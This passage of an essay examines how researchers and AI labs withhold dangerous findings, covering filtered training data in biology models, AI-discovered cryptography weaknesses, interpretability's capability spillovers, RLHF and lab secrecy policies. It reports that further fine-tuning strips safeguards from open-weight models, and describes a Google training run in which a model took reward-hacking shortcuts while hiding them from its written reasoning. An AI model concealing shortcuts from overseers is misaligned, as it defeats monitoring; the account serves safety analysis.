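Urbina and colleagues most wanted to reach other developers of drug-design software. Those developers could restrict access to their programs without seeing the molecules, so they lost nothing when the paper left out the list. Officials who regulate chemicals might have had some use for the list, but a company can show it to them privately.

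### Training data without the viruses

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the data before training, then release the weights of a model that never learned it.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, a model of DNA that it released with several partners in 2025. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of genetic code, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. They then published the weights, code and data. In their tests, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses.

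The start-up EvolutionaryScale had taken similar precautions in 2024 with ESM3, a model of proteins. It removed data on viruses and certain toxins before training the version it released, which had 1.4 billion weights, and it withheld the weights of the largest version, which had 98 billion.

Outside researchers soon found that the exclusion in Evo 2 was easy to weaken. In 2025 James Black, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues trained the model further on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. This made it better at predicting other human viruses, including some in neither set of training data. On one test involving the virus that causes COVID-19, it ranked pairs of variants correctly about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This ability is weak, and nobody in the study made a virus. That year Boyi Wei and colleagues also reported that further training could quickly restore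 some of the excluded knowledge, and that the original weights already held some relevant information, presumably learned from related sequences.

Evo 2's developers removed viral genomes from the model's training data. These genomes are short, and scientists share thousands of them in open databases, so a user can put them back.

Removing a subject from a model's training text has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different training data. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged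 documents from the last stage and restored the nearly half that it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version that didn't present the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

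The researchers then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by training the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted relearning it throughout. Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned a dangerous subject, and several hundred steps or fewer of further training can undo those safeguards.

When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this, but further training undid it, even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

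| Safeguard | Against further training on the missing biology | Against a prompt that contains the answer | Against both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | Held | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Filtered data and circuit breaking | Held | Held | Failed |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so a model that repeats it adds little. This argument is convincing for a single passage, but less so for an AI agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

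It is also unclear how far the result extends. The exam tested recall of facts, a small part of what an attacker would need. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one scored about 50% on the full exam. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and a well-funded group could retrain a model for much longer.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the studies so far that filtering is more durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering than when it removes a niche topic or a habit such as abusive language. One team found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It is hard to tell why, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. Larger models might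 also need stricter filtering, since they can learn from fewer examples.

Filtering also makes models less useful to honest users, such as a vaccine researcher who downloads a model that lacks virology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model as a service could connect it to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only.

### Files for approved applicants

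Researchers can restrict parts of a paper in the same way. In October 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues about companies that make DNA to order. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous genes. The team suspected that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of these genes that were different enough to escape the comparison but similar enough to work.

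The team used computers to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them. Before publishing anything, the team told the software makers and the relevant authorities, and helped develop updates. The updated programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to keep their function. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked.

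The published paper describes the weakness, the repair and the results. It leaves out the altered sequences and some of the code, which would help someone find the versions that still escape detection. A nonprofit in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds that material. It sorts the files into tiers by how dangerous they are, checks who applicants are and why they want access, and has them sign an agreement not to pass the files on. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to continue this work. *Science*, which normally expects authors to share their data, accepted the arrangement.

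The H5N1 board wanted something like this in 2012 but could not get it. The Microsoft team had an easier task. It had about two years to prepare, and the people who most needed the files were a fairly small group of software makers, DNA companies and biosecurity researchers, whereas flu surveillance involves many more people.

The number of readers matters a great deal. Suppose each approved reader has a 1% chance of leaking the files, on purpose or by accident, independently of the others. With 20 readers, there is an 82% chance that nobody leaks. With 500, it is less than 1%. (The 1% is invented, and careful vetting should lower it.)

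Tiers also rely heavily on the judgment of whoever reviews applications. A strict committee may turn away a student in a country it knows little about and still approve a spy with a real university post. Researchers must also register or apply to get the collection of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their retraining test, which slows down honest researchers who want to check the result. The papers were already in journals, so the restriction mainly keeps people from skipping the work of selecting them.

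### Three findings in cryptography

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much to publish about three sets of findings in cryptography. OpenAI took part in the third announcement.

| Finding | Did people already rely on the cryptography? | Who heard early | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK (July) | No | Its designers, in June | Full paper and working code |
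| Attack on some lattice problems (30 November) | Yes, but the attack is far beyond any computer | Outside cryptographers, from 16 November | Full mathematical results |
| Weaknesses announced with OpenAI (5 December) | Yes | The US government, months before | News that the weaknesses exist |

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate in the US standards agency NIST's contest to find signatures that future quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

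The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest keys from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If every step takes equally long, the old method would have taken the same server about 28,000 years. The code works only against the smallest keys, and the larger ones are still impractical to break.

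Nobody had deployed HAWK, so criminals had nothing to attack with the code, and not adopting the scheme was enough to deal with the flaw. Other cryptographers could use the code to check the claim on their own machines, and finding such flaws is the purpose of the contest. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

The November finding was about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of NIST's new post-quantum standards rely on hard lattice problems, so people were already using this kind of cryptography. Anthropic gave the results to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. Some of them belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why publication did no immediate harm. The attack needs a large quantum computer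 and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest standard keys. Older attacks need much less computation, and even they are infeasible. The group expects somebody to improve the new attack soon and wants researchers to find out whether any improvement would threaten real systems, which they can do only if they have the mathematics.

The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people use now, and replacing it is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to replace it, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The weaknesses are serious but not an immediate emergency. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

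HAWK's designers and NIST could not have judged the July attack without seeing it. But a bank can respond to the December warning without knowing which algorithm is weak, because it would be given much the same advice in any case, which is to move to the post-quantum standards, since they rest on different mathematics. The labs could therefore withhold the names of the weak algorithms and still tell defenders how to respond. In 2012 the flu laboratories had no such general remedy, and they needed the list of genetic changes.

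### What the December announcement gave away

A competent attacker can learn a good deal even from the few facts in the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that success wasn't just one lab's luck and that a search with a strong AI model is likely to work.

Announcing that an attack works can change whether others search for it at all. Suppose an intelligence agency would value a working attack at $200 million and expects the search to cost $20 million. If it gives the search a 5% chance of success, the expected gain is $10 million, and it spends the money on something else. If the announcement raises its estimate to 50%, the expected gain is $100 million, and the search is worth funding. These figures are invented, but the publicity about GPT-3 seems to have influenced rival labs in the same way.

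Few attackers can act on the hint, because the search takes a very capable model, a lot of computing power and people who can check the mathematics. The organisations with all three may already have been searching. Anthropic had shown in July that a model could find flaws that experts had missed in cryptographic designs, and it ended its article by asking what researchers should do if a model broke something in real use.

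Saying nothing would have revealed less, but in late November people were already speculating online that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* called those rumours unfounded. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from people misreading the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI labs were withholding breakthroughs.

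The vague official warnings did little to calm people. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the National Security Agency did not specify the affected systems in its 2 December advisory. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to switch quickly. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people panic when they lack solid information, and that panic makes a large technical upgrade more expensive. An organisation with a thousand systems has to decide which to replace first, and knowing which ones are affected would help it choose.

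People also try to guess what was left out. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA published guidance on the same day telling operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. The guidance may not point to what was withheld, because it covers methods that the government had not approved for those networks anyway, but readers could naturally take it as a list of candidates.

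### Keeping the finding and the model apart

Withholding a finding does little good if anyone can ask the same model to find it again. Doing so would cost about $100,000 if it cost as much as the HAWK attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted access to the results, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

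The NSA wants to go further, and its concerns include theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work. A December 2026 Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, at the agency's request, AI research on breaking cryptography. The NSA is also considering security clearances for these researchers and a first look at any significant finding. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make these decisions.

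The NSA's approach combines limits on disclosure with limits on research, but Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, separates them. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports care in disclosing attacks on deployed systems but opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can count on discoveries staying inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which is a reason to read the article's reassurances about cryptography with some care, though it has little bearing on this point. Unlike redaction, a pause would stop the labs from looking for the next weak algorithm, so nobody could warn its users.

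Privacy International objects to sharing attacks secretly with intelligence agencies. It prefers the way Anthropic handled the lattice results, which outside cryptographers saw first. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks other people's codes, so it could gain from knowing about a weakness that everyone else still has. But sharing the details with a larger group of outside experts would bring back the problem of leaks. A leak of the December findings could do real damage, whereas the attack the November group saw was useless in practice.

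### When a cut holds

Cutting out the dangerous part of a paper protects people for as long as that part is hard to recreate from the rest. Defenders must be able to act without the missing part, or be few enough to receive it in confidence, and they must finish before someone else recreates it.

The December announcement meets the second condition fairly well, and nobody outside the labs and governments can judge whether it meets the first. It may only narrowly meet or miss the third. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves until the middle of 2027, and many organisations with less money and older equipment will take longer. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models matched the best released models after about three months. The models that found the weaknesses were still unreleased in December, so open-weight models will take longer than that to match them, but not necessarily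 long enough.

It is much harder to cut the dangerous part out of a method for training a capable model. The same instructions produce a translator, a tutor or a writer of fraudulent emails, so there is no dangerous paragraph to remove. Developers can leave out details, but Cottier estimates that knowing GPT-3's exact settings saved copiers little, and DeepSeek soon matched o1 even though OpenAI had kept most of its method secret.

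Training data is a better place to cut, because a developer can remove virology and still have a model that is good at history or programming. This works only if the dangerous subject is separate from the useful ones. In computer security it often isn't, because defenders have to find and understand a flaw to fix it, just as attackers do to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a model's ability to attack computers without weakening its ability to defend them.

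## Can safety research be kept apart from research that makes AI more capable?

The same explanation of how neural networks work may help one reader find a model's hidden faults and another design a faster model. Safety researchers call the unintended help to the second reader a capabilities externality. Deciding what to leave out of a paper on how networks work is therefore harder than keeping virology out of a model, where the developer knows roughly which training documents to delete. The worry is mainly that such papers will speed up AI development, since the readers most able to use them work at AI companies.

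The argument has been liveliest over interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. Nobody can simply read a model's weights and tell why it gave a particular answer. Researchers try to work this out, partly hoping to catch a model that behaves well in tests but would behave badly later.

### The dispute over publishing interpretability

In 2023 several safety researchers debated how much of this work to publish. Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability, thinks that aligning a network requires understanding it very well, perhaps well enough to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. People with that much understanding could probably also build far better networks, since engineers found the current designs largely by guesswork. Bushnaq describes safety and capabilities research as "all one tech tree", as in a strategy game where each invention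 unlocks the next. Quantum mechanics similarly has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. But he was not very worried about the papers of 2023, because he thought interpretability was still too primitive to help either safety or capabilities much.

Optimists and pessimists both argue from the fact that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. Optimists say one more interpretability paper therefore adds a lot to safety research and very little to capabilities research. Pessimists say most of the people able to use a new insight will use it to improve models, which is also easier than making them safe. If that is easier because engineers already have many ways to improve a model, one more will help them little. But if they are all stuck on the same obstacle, a paper that removes it will help them a great deal.

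Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that there is no general answer. They advised researchers to estimate how much each result advances safety compared with capability, and to choose its readers accordingly. An author can send a private document to a few colleagues, post on a forum for safety researchers, put out a preprint, or submit to a large conference. Each option reaches more readers than the one before, but a smaller proportion of them care about safety. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that publishing one more example of a known mechanism is low-risk, while a basic discovery about how networks learn might change how companies build them. They also warned that a few results have most of the impact, so five harmless papers are little evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless too.

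Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, favoured publishing nearly everything. He wanted a large field with many academics in it, which secrecy would prevent, and he thought indirect effects were too hard to predict to worry much about. But he thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve a model without teaching them anything about how it works. He also thought that choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to publish. Stephen Casper similarly suggested that researchers should often avoid projects whose results would be too risky to publish.

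Nate Soares of MIRI supported interpretability research but thought it would become dangerous if it succeeded. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI, and he accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if researchers ever understood neural networks well enough to help with alignment, they would stumble on serious capability improvements first. He wanted researchers from different organisations to form a group, share freely within it, and promise not to use what they learned to build more powerful systems. He also thought it much more important for companies to stop publishing direct capability research.

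Others objected to open-ended study rather than to publication. They wanted researchers to study what models value and how to change it, so that the findings would mostly be useful for alignment. One example is activation addition. Researchers record how a model's internal activity differs between two contrasting prompts, then add that difference while the model is writing to shift its behaviour in the chosen direction. Defenders of broader research replied that a targeted project can only answer questions somebody has thought to ask. Targeting also doesn't fully separate safety research from capabilities research, since a company could use activation addition to make a model more obedient or more persuasive.

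### Counting in months

A simple test makes these disagreements easier to compare. Let *s* be the number of months by which publishing a result brings good safety methods forward, and *c* the number by which it brings dangerous AI forward. Publishing helps if *s* is larger than *c*. (All the numbers here are invented to illustrate the test.)

Suppose an interpretability paper would bring safety forward by three months and dangerous AI by one (*c* = 1). Publishing it is a net gain of two months for safety. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that some reader turns the paper into a breakthrough that brings dangerous AI forward by 24 months. The average value of *c* becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 24 = 3.3, so publishing loses 0.3 months on average, even though it gains two months nine times out of ten.

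The benefit may be just as uncertain. A 5% chance that the paper brings safety forward by 24 months instead of 3 raises the average value of *s* to 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 24 = 4.05, and the answer changes back.

| Assumption | Average *s* | Average *c* | Net gain from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess for both | 3 months | 1 month | +2 months |
| Small chance of a capability breakthrough | 3 months | 3.3 months | −0.3 months |
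| Small chance of a breakthrough on each side | 4.05 months | 3.3 months | +0.75 months |

In the second row, publishing breaks even when the chance of a capability breakthrough is 2 in 23, or about 9%. A reviewer should therefore publish if they estimate the chance at 5% but not if they estimate it at 12%. There is no evidence in the record of AI forecasting that anyone can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 12% one.

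How soon another lab would make the same breakthrough can settle some of these cases. If another lab would make it within six months anyway, the paper can bring it forward by at most six months. The average *c* in the second row then falls from 3.3 months to 1.5, and publishing is worthwhile again.

People who agree on the test may still choose very different values for *s*. A writer known as 1a3orn argued that interpretability tools will improve the way ordinary programming tools do, with thousands of users reporting faults and making small changes. On that view secrecy does a lot of harm, and 1a3orn would accept AI arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. Someone who expects progress to come from one or two deep insights has less reason to want thousands of users.

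The test also treats every month as equally valuable, which is doubtful. If safety methods would otherwise arrive ten years too late, getting them two months sooner makes almost no difference.

### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Most of the 2023 debate was about what might happen, but people also argued over one real case. In March 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that small components of a transformer, which they named induction heads, explain much of a language model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains "Dr" again, an induction head finds the first "Dr" and makes the model more likely to continue with "Okafor", the word that followed it.

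Induction heads are part of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each token with the tokens before it. A text of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Engineers had looked for years for replacements that needed less computation, but the ones they found were worse at language.

One family of replacements, state-space models, reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. If *u*ᵢ stands for the current token and *x*ᵢ for the summary, the update is

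*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ,

where training sets the matrices **A** and **B**. During training, a fast algorithm can process a whole text this way in a number of steps that grows as *n* log *n* instead of *n*².

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested existing state-space models on two small puzzles to find out what the models lacked. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had linked both puzzles to learning from a prompt. In the induction puzzle, the model has to recall which token came after a special marker. In the associative recall puzzle, it sees several letter-number pairs, then one of the letters again, and has to give the matching number. The models did poorly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that they were bad at remembering what followed an event and at comparing distant tokens.

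They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part stores the last few tokens, and another can store an item for the rest of the text. Multiplications between them let the layer compare tokens. The results below cover two-layer models on the puzzles and models with about 125 million weights on web text, where lower perplexity is better.

| | Induction puzzle | Associative recall puzzle | Perplexity on web text |
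|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

So within nine months, a paper about how transformers work had helped people design a competitor to them. In February 2023 some of the same researchers extended the idea in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). They again tested designs on puzzles they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". A model built with their layer, Hyena, matched a transformer with 335 million weights while using 20% less computing.

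| Length of text (*n*) | *n*² | *n* log₂ *n* | Ratio of the two | Measured speed-up of Hyena over optimised attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | – |
| 8,000 tokens | 64 million | 104,000 | 620 | 2 times |
| 64,000 tokens | 4.1 billion | 1 million | 4,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million tokens | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 | – |

The measured gains are much smaller than the ratios because the formulas count steps and ignore how long each one takes, and chips are very fast at the matrix multiplications that attention needs. The advantage still grows with the length of the text, and it matters to anyone who wants a model to read whole books or work for hours on a large program.

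The researcher James Payor admired Anthropic's work on transformers but cited Hyena as a reason to think that publishing it had done harm. Chan says that alarm about H3 helped prompt the 2023 debate. But as far as he knew, none of the capability advances that people had credited to interpretability had contributed to a leading model or held up at larger scale.

### What became of these designs

Chan's verdict needs updating, because relatives of H3 now run inside large models. In December 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, published *Mamba*, a state-space model whose basic block borrows from H3's. It was the first model without attention to match the performance of a strong transformer recipe. Gu and Dao also tested Mamba on the induction puzzle, after training it on sequences of 256 tokens, with sequences of up to about a million.

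NVIDIA still builds language models with Mamba. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion weights that combines Mamba layers with attention layers. On long answers, the model produced text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi-K2.6, two other large open-weight models, with similar accuracy. NVIDIA ran its own model with different software from the others, which may account for some of the gap. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the smallest version of Nemotron-H, an earlier NVIDIA model, has about six Mamba layers for every attention layer.

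Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, uses a more direct descendant of Hyena called StripedHyena 2. Evo 2 can process a million letters of DNA at once, which would take a great deal of computation with attention alone.

It is less clear how much of this the induction-heads paper caused. Fu and colleagues also credit linear attention, an older way of reducing the computation attention needs, and the associative recall puzzle dates from before Anthropic existed. Their results suggest that the puzzles mattered less for hybrid models, which have become the usual form, because two ordinary attention layers supplied almost everything that H3 was built to provide. With two such layers added, H3 reached a perplexity of 19.6, and Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction puzzle, reached 19.8.

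Mamba's main advance was to abandon the fixed rule that H3 applies to every token. Mamba's rule changes with the token, so it can keep some tokens and ignore others. On a puzzle that requires this, *Mamba* reports scores of 57.0% for H3's outer design and 56.4% for Mamba's when both used the same older inner layer, and 99.8% for Mamba with its new inner layer. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these models, calls H3 the last and most successful attempt to build one with a fixed rule.

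Other developers reached similar designs by another route. Three of every four layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, use a method called Gated DeltaNet. It keeps a fixed-size summary, lets old contents fade, and writes only the difference between what the summary already holds for a token and what it should hold. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares this mix of layers with full attention in two otherwise similar models. The model with the mix scored higher on eight of nine tests and averaged 53.8% against 49.9%.

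The Qwen Team traces this method to linear attention and doesn't mention H3 as a source. There is a looser connection through Mamba, because Gated DeltaNet's inventors presented it in 2024 as an improvement on Mamba's second version. Alibaba also replaced the remaining attention layers with a version that examines only the most relevant blocks of text, an idea that doesn't appear to draw on interpretability. With so many groups working on the same bottleneck, someone would probably have found a good hybrid without Anthropic's paper, perhaps a few months later.

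For the induction-heads paper, *c* was above zero but probably small. Nobody outside the leading American labs can be sure, because those labs no longer publish their architectures. The value of *s* is no easier to estimate. The paper gave interpretability researchers one of their best-known worked examples, but in 2023 even the field's defenders conceded that interpretability had not yet done much for the safety of real models.

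### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback had a much larger effect on the industry, and it began as safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a good backflip. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices. If clips A and B score *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

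exp(*r*ᴬ) / (exp(*r*ᴬ) + exp(*r*ᴮ)).

A clip that scores one point higher than another should win their comparison about 73% of the time. The robot practised to raise its score, and learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on web pages. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on examples and human feedback, and reported that people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. For a model of GPT-3's full size, the feedback stage took less than 2% of the computation used in the original training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November.

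The technique made models more helpful, more polite and less likely to give dangerous advice. It also gave OpenAI a product that attracted an estimated 100 million users in two months, after which a great deal of money went into AI research. A company can't easily sell a chatbot that ignores questions or insults customers, so making models do what people want also made them easier to sell.

Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He thought the simplest plausible plan for aligning powerful AI was to have people judge what a system does, with help from other AI systems where necessary, and train the system on those judgements. In his view, researchers had to get the basic version working before they could study where it fails, for instance when a task is too complicated for people to judge. He also thought the work had not accelerated AI very much, because companies could have trained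 models to imitate good examples instead, which worked nearly as well. If safety researchers had held the method back, he argued, people would have underestimated what language models could do for longer, and progress might then have come more suddenly. He added that improving the technique doesn't automatically count as progress on alignment.

Critics answered that ChatGPT had set off a race among AI companies, and that feedback training did much to make it pleasant to use. They also doubted the safety benefit. In 2023 Casper, Xander Davies and colleagues catalogued problems with the method, some of which they considered fundamental. People make mistakes and can be fooled, so a model trained to win their approval may learn to give convincing answers even when they are wrong.

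The evidence on acceleration is mixed. Training on examples written by people had already made OpenAI's models much better at following instructions, which supports Christiano, but people liked the models even more after feedback training. We can't know whether ChatGPT would have been as popular in late 2022 if it had been trained only on examples. OpenAI was already selling access to its models by then, so it had strong reasons to find some way to make them easier to use. If Christiano's group had not published in 2017, OpenAI might have taken months longer, but probably not years.

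Developers still use human feedback, but they now combine it with other training methods. In June 2026 NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra along with the reward model it had used for human feedback. Much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's later training relied instead on tasks that a program can check and on the outputs of more than ten specialised models.

Human feedback supports the idea of a single tech tree better than induction heads do, because engineers used the safety technique itself, for almost exactly the purpose its inventors had described. To use the induction-heads paper, they had to turn an observation about one design into a different design. Editing the 2017 paper could not have separated how to make a model follow people's wishes from how to make it more useful.

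### A training mistake that Google published

Publishing some details of training helps safety without helping competitors much. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

Google reported that the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning might have thought the penalty was working. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes while reasoning.

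OpenAI researchers had already published a similar result in 2025. Google added evidence that a company can make this mistake by accident, and figures showing how misleading the result can be. Other developers could use the report to check their own training code.

A rival would learn little from the report about how to build a better model, except that Google penalises shortcuts, which most competitors could have guessed. Someone who wanted a model to hide its intentions might get a hint from the report, but that hint was already in the 2025 paper. *c* is therefore close to zero, and the report passes the test even if it brings safety forward by only a week or two.

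Publishing the mistake may have hurt Google, because a company that admits its errors gives its critics material. The prospect of criticism could discourage such reports more than the fear of helping competitors does. A training accident is also unusually easy to discuss separately from capabilities, because Google could explain what went wrong without explaining what makes its models good. A theory of how networks learn would help explain both.

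### MIRI's secret research

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing one, usually based on an expected safety benefit. Part of the reason, illustrated by Soares's two analogies, was that nobody could tell which theoretical insights would later make AI more powerful.

MIRI also intended the policy to help its researchers think more freely. It said they had been avoiding promising ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas would be safe to share. They said this was easier at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Keeping results private by default let them consider an idea before deciding who should hear it. MIRI also believed that outsiders would gain little from its half-formed ideas, and that explaining them would take time away from research.

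MIRI expected secrecy to cause substantial problems. It would be harder to recruit and assess new staff, help other researchers, get useful criticism, and persuade donors to pay for work they couldn't see. Secrecy would also add administrative and social burdens. The fear about donors, at least, was exaggerated, since MIRI received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020, more than half of what it spent that year.

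MIRI had been looking for a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand and align than networks trained by gradual adjustment of their weights. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. In an online discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the project "absolutely the right bet" but said it had produced essentially nothing.

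Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes, but it may have contributed, because outside mathematicians could not look for flaws in a theory they had never seen. The update describes the abandoned approach only in general terms, so other researchers could not learn much about which paths to avoid. The policy's main benefit, avoiding harm from published results, also went untested, because if the private results didn't work, publishing them would probably have done little harm.

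### Conjecture's three categories

Conjecture, a London start-up, tried a more formal system. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, was the student who had copied GPT-2 in 2019 and then decided not to release it. In July 2022 the company published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, partly so that outsiders could hold it to the rules and partly in the hope that other organisations would adopt similar ones.

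| Category | Who may know | How it moves to the next category |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of two organisations | Everyone on the project must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

Conjecture required any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable to start as secret. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to every secret and private project. Staff could not tell outsiders that Conjecture was interested in a way to train networks faster, even if it was already published, because that would draw attention to the technique. Anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including a senior manager, would lose their job.

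The lists were meant to limit leaks, which become more likely as more people know a secret, as with restricted files. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21%. A secret shared with five such people has a 77% chance of staying secret.

Conjecture expected the rules to be hard on its staff. Many were young immigrants who mostly socialised with colleagues, and they could no longer discuss their work with some of them. The company considered adding a trusted friend to a secret project purely for emotional support, because it thought lonely people were more likely to leak. It also advised employees not to boast to romantic partners.

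Readers who welcomed the policy still expected it to be slow. One pointed out that outside advisers might take months to answer a question a team needed settled in days. Another noted that a secret becomes harder to declassify as more people learn it, because each of them gains a veto. Leahy would also be the only person who knew everything, so he would have nobody to consult about the company's whole strategy. The policy covers in detail who may approve a release, but it gives them only five examples to help them recognise dangerous information, all about training networks faster.

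In *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (November 2022), Conjecture judged that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It blamed slow research cycles, too much polishing and the time spent on fundraising, and did not mention its secrecy rules as a cause. Because many short experiments in the field were never published, it planned to release unfinished work much faster while keeping hazardous results secret.

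Many people had praised the policy, but as far as Conjecture knew, only one other organisation had privately adopted something similar, and none had publicly committed to it. Soares's proposed network would have needed several organisations that had compatible rules and trusted each other to follow them.

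## How do laws and research institutions draw the line?

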